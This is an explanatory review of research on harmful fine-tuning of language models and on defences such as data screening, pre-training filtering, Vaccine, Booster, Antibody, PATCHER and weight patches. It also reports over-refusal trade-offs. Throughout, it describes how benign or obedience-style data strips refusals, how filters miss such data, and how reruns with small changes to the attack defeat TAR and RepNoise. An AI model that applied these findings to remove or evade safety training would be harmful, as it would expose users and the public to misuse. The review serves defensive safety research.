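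OpenAI may also have helped keep the refusals stable. The researchers trained these models through its API, and Fraser and colleagues had found signs in 2025 that the company was adding safety measures to customers' fine-tuning. Such measures could preserve refusals without protecting contextual privacy. The models trained on the synthetic helpful data lost the most privacy, but Goel and colleagues don't report AgentHarm results for them, so it is unclear whether these models also kept their refusals.

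In Llama 3, the damage appeared mainly in the late layers, where Guo and colleagues also found much of the loss of refusals. These layers favoured withholding sensitive information before fine-tuning and sharing it afterwards. The direction in the activations that separated answers that protected private information from answers that leaked it had largely reversed by the last layer, while a similar direction for common-sense questions barely changed. This analysis used only 50 scenarios and one model.

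Removing the training examples that pointed furthest away from the privacy direction reduced the damage. Without the worst 10% of the empathetic conversations, GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 24.3% to 14.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%. The team doesn't report what happens after removing a random 10%, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. Replacing half of the synthetic helpful data with control data only reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 98.1% to 65%.

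Developers can also limit what the assistant sees. *HEAMS* (2026) tested assistants on tasks where they should use some personal details and withhold others. With all stored memories in the prompt, the assistants revealed 50.8% of the details they should have withheld, compared with 1.2% without any. A system that retrieved memories only when a task needed them reduced the figure to 16.7%, but it also supplied only 57.5% of the details the assistant was allowed to use, down from 96.5%.

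## Filtering the data

A provider can screen the examples that customers upload for fine-tuning, to keep the model's refusals intact. A developer can also remove material from the pre-training data, which limits what the model can reveal after losing its refusals but doesn't protect the refusals themselves.

### Screening for harmful examples

OpenAI already screened customers' data in 2023, but its screen flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team then tested the examples with other tools. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Perspective API flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. GPT-4 judged each request and answer together against a usage policy and gave all 100 examples the worst possible score.

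A better judge could therefore stop openly harmful data. But every example in the test was harmful, so the test did not measure how often a judge would wrongly flag harmless ones. If a judge flagged 1% of harmless examples, a customer with 5,000 of them would have 50 flagged, and somebody would have to review or delete those.

The ten obedience examples contained nothing toxic and passed every filter that the team tried, even GPT-4, but fine-tuning on them removed most of the model's refusals. Screening also requires the provider to inspect its customers' data, which Qi and colleagues say raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

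### Scoring ordinary examples for likely damage

Ordinary task data contain no harmful content for such filters to detect. *DataShield*, released in June 2026, instead scores each example by how far it is likely to push a particular model towards compliance. Its researchers consider this shift towards compliance the main cause of the damage.

They start by finding a direction for compliance in the model's activations. They pair each of 100 harmful requests with one answer that complies and one that refuses, run both through the model, and average the activations over the tokens of each answer. At each layer, the compliance direction is

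v = average activation for complying answers − average activation for refusals

Next, they choose the layer where this direction best separates the two kinds of answer, with the two groups far apart along v and the answers within each group close together. This was the 14th layer in two Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5.

At that layer, after scaling v to a length of 1, they give each training example a score:

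score = ( h(training answer) − h(model's own answer) ) · v

Here h is the average activation over an answer. A high score means the customer's answer lies further in the compliant direction than the model's own answer would. The score is close to zero when the two answers are similar, which fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers replace the average over the model's answer with the activation at the prompt's last token. They then rank the examples and delete those with the highest scores.

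To test the ranking, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune models on 1,000 examples at a time. Llama 3 fulfilled 12.8% of one set of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 37.0% after fine-tuning on random examples from Dolly. The rate was 91.0% after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples and 2.0% after fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones.

Llama Guard was poor at identifying which examples in the same data would raise the rate. The examples it rated most dangerous raised it to 82.5%, but those it rated safest raised it to 66.8%, also well above the result for random examples.

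A provider would more likely delete the worst examples and train on the rest. The researchers tried this with 10,000 examples from each dataset, removing the 20% with the highest scores. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column shows how much of the increase the filter prevented.

| Model and data | Before training | All examples | Filtered examples | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
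| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 86% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% | 39% |

The filter helped in every case, but only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca came close to its original safety. Training on less data explains little of the benefit, because GradSafe, an older method, removed the same number of examples and prevented less than 10% of the increase in five of the six cases.

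DataShield took half an hour to rank 10,000 examples on one graphics processor. SEAL, the slowest method in the comparison, took 40 hours on two. LARF took about ten minutes. It came second in all six cases, and in the closest it was less than one percentage point behind the best method.

Losing data may be a bigger drawback than the computing time. High-scoring examples from Dolly tended to have long answers, and many were brainstorming tasks or open questions, including a question about parenting that had a thoughtful answer. Low-scoring examples were more often classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. A customer building a brainstorming assistant could lose many of the most useful examples. The researchers did not measure how well models trained on the filtered data performed their tasks. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so only the provider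 of a closed model could use it.

### Harm that no single example contains

Screening relies on harm being visible in individual examples, so that a provider can remove the bad ones and safely train on the rest. This is a reasonable assumption for openly harmful data, but models also lose refusals after benign fine-tuning, which is evidence against it. The fine-tuning loss is a sum over all examples, so many small effects in the same direction can add up. *DataShield* itself attributes the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of the whole dataset. When Llama 3 was trained on the 80% of Dolly examples that the filter kept, 71% of the increase in attack success remained.

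Guo and colleagues' selection experiment also casts doubt on the assumption, because fine-tuning on even the examples ranked least likely to conflict with safety removed many refusals. DataShield's lowest-scoring examples did far less damage, but DataShield used LoRA, which also did much less damage than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' tests on small datasets. A safe subset may therefore exist only under some training settings.

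The risk of an example also depends on the model. The same answer may be close to what one model would have written and far from what another would, so a provider can't compile a permanent list of dangerous examples. Researchers also disagree about what these examples look like. He, Xia and Henderson earlier pointed to lists and mathematical formats, while DataShield picks out open questions with long answers.

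Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that attackers can also defeat such filters with harmless-looking data, so a dataset that passes screening may still produce an unsafe model.

### Screening for personal data

Some personal details, such as email addresses, are easy to detect because they have a standard format. Yet neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's fine-tuning service stopped Chen and colleagues from uploading lists of names and email addresses. The researchers recommend that providers check fine-tuning data strictly for potential privacy leaks.

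A provider could reasonably question a dataset that contains only names and addresses. But a company's support tickets also contain both, usually for legitimate reasons. A detector can find an address in a ticket, but it can't determine from the text whether the company has permission to use it.

The customer or provider could instead redact the details before training. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares fixed text patterns, Microsoft's Presidio and combinations of the two. Presidio can recognise names it has not seen before, but it takes more computing time. The paper also measures how many ordinary business terms each design preserves, because deleting too much can make the data useless. Furukawa and Oprea found that Presidio sometimes replaced details in their medical and legal data with the wrong type of placeholder, an error that a model learns when it is trained on that text.

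*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) describes a less drastic method for email addresses. It keeps each address in the data but makes it appear less often, on the assumption that repetition encourages memorisation. The method reduced extraction by about 80% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It gives little protection to someone whose address appears only once, and Furukawa and Oprea's results cast some doubt on the assumption about repetition.

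Filtering one person's details can affect other people's privacy. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* reports that adding personal data to the training set increased memorisation of other people's data by up to 7.5 times. Thorough filtering might therefore protect some of the people whose details it misses. Removing only the addresses a model is known to leak is less reliable, because the retrained model may leak different ones.

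### Removing knowledge before training

Users can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, so screening by a provider can't protect it. But its developer can limit the knowledge the model gains in training, before releasing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biological knowledge related to weapons. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the full data for some and filtered data for others.

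The filter starts with a list of terms taken from scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier can then select which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training. A milder version used the classifier for the final part of training, where it removed 4.96% of the documents instead of the 9.36% flagged by the list.

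Running the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing spent on training a model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. The team saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

To see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the filtered subject. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

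Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' performance on questions about the subject either. The same training quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge the model already has, and Wikipedia text is unlikely to teach a filtered model much about such a specialised subject.

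O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can train for 100 steps can probably train for thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The public dataset they used, along with its related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and material on truly dangerous methods would probably be harder to obtain.

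### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model lacks the facts removed from its training data, but it can still read and apply them if somebody supplies them. The team used an AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The danger is smaller when an attacker must find the right paper first, since someone who can do that already has much of what the model would provide. An assistant with a search tool, however, can do some of the finding for the attacker.

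O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could give a filtered version access to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user, such as a biologist, needs it.

### How quickly a model can catch up

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured recovery differently and found much less resistance. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents with the most medical content, which contained 20% of the training tokens. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model, with about one billion weights, needed only 100,000 tokens.

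This doesn't contradict the 300-million-token result. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. The unfiltered model also hadn't been fine-tuned on medical papers, so its performance was fairly easy to match. The models and subjects differed too. Still, the much lower figure shows that the amount of fine-tuning a filter withstands depends heavily on the test.

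Glarou and Jaggi also tried using the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 steps during pre-training, they added a step that made some of this text less likely. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up. This was about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but only 0.010% of the tokens in its pre-training.

More precise filtering may also help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although these models are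 tiny by current standards.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows nothing about a subject is harder to train to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

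### Knowledge and behaviour

The results are weaker when developers filter out toxic or generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered this way did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest this is because specialised facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

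Filtering pre-training data limits what a model knows, but refusing is a behaviour, so there is little reason to expect filtering to stop fine-tuning from removing it. A filtered model could lose its refusals as easily as any other and then try to answer every harmful request. Its answers would be less useful on the filtered subject, but it could still help with fraud or harassment, which require little specialised knowledge.

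### Whether this could work for personal data

Private facts seem well suited to pre-training filters in some ways. A phone number is precise, usually appears in few documents, and can't be worked out from general knowledge. But personal details appear in text on every subject, so a developer can't remove them by excluding one topic. Filtering also can't stop a model from guessing a work email address that follows a company's usual format.

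One option is to exclude websites known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. *Llama 2* (2023) says that Meta tried to do this with certain sites. Chen and colleagues think this may be why fine-tuning recovered no correct Enron addresses from Llama 2. But the same method recovered 4.8% of the places where people mentioned in Wikipedia articles lived, compared with at most 0.8% for jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning could therefore help extract facts that were probably in the training data.

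This contrast is weak evidence that exclusion worked. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers have disclosed about their training data, notes that Meta did not name the sites, so outsiders can't confirm that it excluded the Enron emails. There is no otherwise identical model trained with those emails for comparison. Places are also easier to guess than email addresses.

Later developers report similar or broader measures. For Llama 3, Meta removed web domains with large amounts of personal information and duplicate documents and lines, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal details from all the pre-training data and removing near-duplicate text to reduce memorisation. Removing duplicates could also make a model less likely to memorise personal details that a detector misses.

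These descriptions don't establish how much personal data remains after filtering. A test with planted random numbers could help measure this, just as a similar test could show how much alignment hides. Researchers would add the numbers to the raw data before filtering, in ordinary documents as well as obvious lists.

That test would cover only what the model learned in pre-training. Even a model that passes can still find and share personal details that its developer removed from the training data if it can search the web or read a user's email.

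## Training methods that protect or restore refusals

Filtering misses some damaging examples, so researchers have also tried to change how models are trained. A developer can make a model's refusals harder to remove before anyone fine-tunes it. Whoever runs the fine-tuning can limit how much the refusals weaken, and whoever deploys the model can restore them afterward. A provider with a fine-tuning API can do all three. With an open-weight model, only the developer's protection can slow an attacker, because the attacker can skip the other two.

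A defence can also make the model less useful. One common side effect is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most tests of refusals, so a defence needs testing on harmless requests too.

### Vaccine and Booster

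Vaccine and Booster come from the same research group as the 2024 survey of harmful fine-tuning. Both change the safety training in which a model learns to refuse, so the developer can use them without seeing any customer's data.

Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and Vaccine trains the model to refuse even when they have shifted. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out the calculation. Let S be the loss on safety data, and let h be the output of an attention module, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. The software computes g, the gradient of S with respect to h, and replaces h with

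h + ρ g / ‖g‖

This moves the activations a distance ρ in the direction that raises the safety loss fastest. The model then takes a gradient step to lower S with the shift in place. The objective is therefore

minimise over θ: the maximum of S(θ, h + δ) over all shifts δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

A larger ρ prepares the model for a bigger shift but makes the safety training harder.

Booster works on the weights. Let H be the loss on a set of harmful examples, which is low when the model is likely to give harmful answers. Booster's objective is

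minimise over θ: S(θ) + λ [ H(θ) − H( θ − ε ∇H / ‖∇H‖ ) ]

The bracketed part is how much one harmful training step of size ε would lower the harmful loss. If the step would cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.8λ, and if it would cut it only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Training therefore favours weights from which an attacker makes slow progress. The first term is still necessary because a model that already gives harmful answers would also have a small penalty, since its harmful loss is too low to fall much further.

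In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with ordinary safety training on Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the resulting models with LoRA on several tasks, usually with 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and used a moderation model to judge the answers to 699 malicious requests. The table also includes their own Antibody method and Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples during fine-tuning and limits how far the weights can move.

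| Method | School mathematics: harmful answers | School mathematics: accuracy | General instructions: harmful answers | General instructions: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% | 39.5% | 61.4% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 57.6% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 58.1% |

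Vaccine made almost no difference on mathematics, and on general instructions it did considerably worse than ordinary safety training. Booster cut harmful answers by more than half on mathematics and improved the model's accuracy, but it barely helped on general instructions. The figures for general instructions come from single runs, so small differences in those columns mean little.

Vaccine and Booster protect different parts of the model, so Akram and colleagues combined them in September 2026. Each training step of their hybrid uses Vaccine's safety gradient, adds Booster's penalty, and takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary step. They then fine-tuned each version of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples, with no ordinary data mixed in. Before this fine-tuning, every version refused all the test requests. Afterwards, the hybrid refused 20%, Vaccine alone 30% and Booster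 alone 50%, although the hybrid's answers got the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

The researchers suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content safer, while Booster preserves explicit refusals. But they used only ten test requests, so the refusal rates of 20% and 50% differ by three answers. When they repeated the hybrid run with identical settings, the model refused 40% of requests. They also had no undefended model for comparison and did not measure task performance. As they acknowledge, this is too little evidence to establish a trade-off. It also can't show whether combining the methods helps.

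### Antibody

Antibody, released in March 2026, extends Booster and adds a second protection during fine-tuning. The developer's part tries to put the model in a flat region of the harmful loss, where no small movement of the weights would lower that loss much. It measures flatness as

sharpness(θ) = H(θ) − the minimum of H(φ) over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

and the full objective is

S(θ) + λₜ · sharpness(θ) + λᵣ · R(θ′)

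The software recalculates λₜ at each step. It is zero if the ordinary safety update already reduces sharpness enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the difference. With a constant λₜ, this part of the method is the same as Booster. In the last term, θ′ is the model after one simulated harmful step, and R is its loss on generic refusals. Lowering R trains the model to keep preferring a refusal after an attack has begun.

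The provider then changes the fine-tuning itself. For each training example, the software compares the model's probability of giving the customer's answer y to the prompt x with its probability of giving a generic refusal:

r = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ]

An aligned model should assign a relatively high probability to refusing a harmful prompt, so harmful examples should have a low r and less influence on training. Within each batch, an example's weight is proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. In a batch of two examples with r = 2 and r = −1, setting τ = 1 would give them about 95% and 5% of the weight.

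On school mathematics, flattening alone reduced the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding example weighting lowered it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.2%. Results were similar for Qwen and Gemma models. The protection held when Nguyen and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data to 25%, and harmful answers stayed below 10% when they trained for up to 100 epochs. The protection weakened at high learning rates.

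Antibody did much worse on general instructions, where 24.2% of answers were harmful, about twice the rate for Lisa. General instructions resemble harmful requests more closely than mathematics problems do, which may make harmful requests harder to separate from them. The main comparison measured only harmful answers and task performance, so it doesn't show whether Antibody refuses too many harmless requests. Most of the benefit also depends on the provider weighting the training examples, and someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it without doing so.

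### Training against simulated attacks

To protect open-weight models, a developer has to anticipate longer and stronger attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues proposed to simulate such attacks while training the defence. Their method, TAR, first pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards random values, so that it can no longer use the information. It then repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would and adjusts the original so that the protection survives. In outline, the objective is

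minimise over θ: λ₁ · (average of D(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A) + λ₂ · K(θ)

where A(θ) is the model after attack A, D measures how much of the protection has gone, and K is the loss on ordinary text that the model should still handle.

The team concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the tests they considered, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They designed TAR mainly to block access to knowledge about weapons. A version meant to preserve refusals had only a marginal effect.

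TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update, which soon becomes expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), released in June, introduced a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the model on refusals with the objective

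α · S(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · S(θ)

The first term trains the model to refuse even after the attack has moved its weights by δ, and the second keeps the unattacked model safe. The software then simulates a new attack and repeats the process, 15 times in all. With α = 1, training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent, so the researchers used 0.5.

The basic version took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Running the attack and the defence in parallel cut this to 1.55 times but required much more memory.

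The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They fully fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, according to five AI judges. The main results used Qwen3-Max as the judge, and the other four were a check.

| Safety training | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.5 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
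|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 36.1% | 41.2% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 38.2% | 35.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 16.9% | 15.7% | 10.2% | 11.5% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate under every judge, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the judge. It beat ordinary safety training by 30 percentage points under Qwen3-Max, but by only three to six under the other four. A student who labelled a sample of answers agreed with most of Qwen3-Max's verdicts, and Qwen3-Max's errors on that sample seem too small to explain why ordinary training scores so much better under the other judges. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all rely on Qwen3-Max.

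The table also shows that Vaccine and Booster did worse than ordinary safety training under all five judges. Nguyen and colleagues had found a clear benefit from Booster on mathematics, but they attacked with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change. Full fine-tuning may change the weights too much for a defence designed around small changes. The models and data also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the type of fine-tuning caused the different results.

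PATCHER gave less protection when the harmful data differed from the examples it had trained on. With one such dataset, attacks succeeded on 71.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1% after ordinary safety training. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, the main attack still succeeded on more than half of the AdvBench requests, down from 91%. When the researchers designed attacks specifically against PATCHER, LoRA with different training settings raised the success rate above 60%, and preference training raised it above 40%. PATCHER also made the small Qwen model harder to jailbreak, although the researchers had not trained it for that.

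The PATCHER model kept its ordinary abilities reasonably well. After fine-tuning on a mixture containing general instructions, it scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. But it learned mathematics less well with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, scoring at most 20.0% instead of 29.6%. The researchers suspect that making a model insensitive to small weight changes also makes small, useful changes less effective. That would be a drawback for the many customers who fine-tune with LoRA, although Booster improved LoRA accuracy in the *Antibody* comparison. None of the tests of PATCHER's usefulness checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

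### Mixing refusals into the customer's data

A much simpler protection is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, substantially improved the safety of Llama models. Because these models had no earlier safety training, the result shows that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't show that they preserve refusals a model has already learned. The study also found that too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless prompts that looked unsafe.

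In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether adding safety data during fine-tuning would preserve GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The table gives the harmfulness rate.

| Customer's data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no refusals added | Refusals added | Fine-tuned with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 100 | 23.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1,000 | 22.1% |

Adding 100 refusals to the harmful fine-tuning data prevented about three quarters of the increase in harmfulness. Adding 1,000 to Alpaca, which has around 52,000 examples, prevented little more than a third and left the model four times as harmful as the original. One likely reason is that refusals made up half of the harmful mixture but only about 2% of the Alpaca mixture. Refusals also directly contradict harmful examples, because both answer the same kind of request, whereas ordinary instructions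 seem to weaken refusals indirectly.

Adding many more refusals might protect the Alpaca model better, but it would probably increase over-refusal, and it would leave less of the training for the customer's task. Lisa shows some of this tradeoff. It gave the best protection on general instructions in the *Antibody* comparison, but it was less accurate on mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning.

An API provider can add example refusals to the training data of every fine-tuning job, and a well-meaning user of an open-weight model can do the same. Neither needs to know which of the other examples are dangerous. The provider can also fine-tune with a general system prompt and add a safety prompt only when the model answers users, as Lyu and colleagues proposed.

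### Constraining the first tokens

If refusals depend mostly on how an answer begins, a provider can protect them by making those first tokens harder to change. The 2024 work on shallow alignment by Qi, Panda and colleagues did this with a different fine-tuning objective. Let p₀ be the probability that the aligned model gives to the next token of a training answer, and p the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to it. For the token in position t, the loss is

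−(2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log(p/p₀) )

where σ again turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

2 / ( 1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ )

At the start p equals p₀, so the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. The multiplier shrinks as training raises the token's probability above p₀, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is high. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With βₜ = 2, the multiplier is about 0.02 and further learning almost stops, while with βₜ = 0.1 it is 0.89 and learning continues almost as usual. The researchers used high values for the first few tokens and low ones for the rest, so the model could still learn the body of each answer.

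This constraint held the attack success rate to 4.6% after harmful fine-tuning. It is probably weakest on tasks where the opening matters, such as classification, because the whole answer may be a single token. The method also requires control of the training software, so it suits a fine-tuning API but doesn't stop someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it in the usual way.

### Repairing the weights afterwards

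After fine-tuning, the organisation deploying the model can try to restore its refusals by training it on safety data again. Guo and colleagues restored refusals this way with only ten examples. Other methods edit the weights directly, which requires no further training and works whatever fine-tuning settings the customer used.

Safe LoRA uses the difference between a model's weights before and after its original safety training to build a matrix C, which approximately projects onto the directions in which that training moved the weights. Where the customer's update BA points too far away from those directions, Safe LoRA replaces it with C·BA. The adjusted update should interfere less with safety, but it may lose something the customer wanted. Antidote, from the group behind Vaccine and Booster, identifies the weights most responsible for harmful answers and sets them to zero.

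The most thorough recent test of such repairs comes from November 2026. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use the kind of refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. They find this direction, v, in the original aligned model and scale it to length 1. They then add

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

to certain weight matrices of the fine-tuned model. If W would produce an output with a component c along v, the patched matrix produces (1 + λ)c. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, the patch strengthens that component by a fifth and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Finding the directions takes a minute or two for a small model, and the same patch fits every model fine-tuned from the same original. Anyone who dislikes the result can remove it.

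In most defence studies, researchers damage a model themselves and then repair it. Han and Takahashi instead tested publicly released models that their makers had fine-tuned for many purposes; a few of the models were meant to be unsafe. They scored each model's resistance to harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones from 0 to 100, higher being better. Some of the harmless requests came from tests designed to provoke false refusals, which helps explain the low acceptance scores.

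| Group, with number of fine-tuned models | Resistance: original | Resistance: fine-tuned | Resistance: patched | Acceptance: original | Acceptance: fine-tuned | Acceptance: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
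| Qwen3.5, 27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

On average, the patch made every group more resistant to harmful requests and less willing to answer harmless ones. In the two larger groups, willingness fell by more than resistance rose. The largest models also lost 2.5 points on general knowledge and reasoning, while the other groups lost nothing. Individually, three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall when safety, resistance to cyber misuse, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability were weighted equally.

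Fine-tuning had not reduced resistance in two of the four groups, so the patch gave those models caution that the original model never had. The clearest loss, in the small Llama models, is partly an artefact, because one of the eight is the pre-trained version, which had no safety training. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

Han and Takahashi also compared their patch with two similar methods on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, which changes the activations while the model answers, raised resistance by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance by 13.8. RESTA, which adds the weight difference between a safe and an unsafe version of the model, raised resistance by 5.9 points and slightly improved acceptance. Their patch raised resistance by 8.5 points and lowered acceptance by 2.1. RESTA is therefore the better choice where over-refusal is the main concern.

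The measurements are uncertain. Three AI judges voted on each answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. With a single judge, the apparent gain in safety sometimes became a loss. The researchers treat the exact figures as a guide to the direction of change. They took the prompts for finding v from the same public tests that they used for scoring, though they used different prompts for each. They did not try attacks designed to defeat the patch.

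### When a small change reverses the result

Researchers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran the tests of two prominent defences, TAR and RepNoise, and found that trivial changes to the tests could make the defences fail. RepNoise pushes a model's activations for harmful questions towards random noise. Its inventors had reported that the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

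The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first changed this by shuffling the examples, and ran each attack five times with the original software and the published model. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so the original result was real, but an attacker can repeat the attack until a run succeeds.

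TAR failed in the same way. The protected model initially scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, the score expected from guessing. The original paper reported that two of three attacks recovered none of the knowledge and the third raised the score to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, all three raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before TAR removed the knowledge.

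The attacks on both defences became more reliable with a standard training program instead of the inventors' own, and with a slightly different learning-rate schedule. The team traced part of TAR's apparent strength to very large gradients in the first few steps, which damaged the model during the attack. Starting the attack more gently avoided this damage and recovered the knowledge TAR was meant to suppress. Fine-tuning on harmless biology text also recovered much of it.

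The test format also affected the results. The first published TAR model scored near chance when the researchers read its preferred answer letter directly, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full replies. TAR's developers later found biology text in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities and released a second version. That version passed the chat-format test, but both versions had serious side effects.

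| Measure | Llama 3 8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, Qi and colleagues' 2023 set | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

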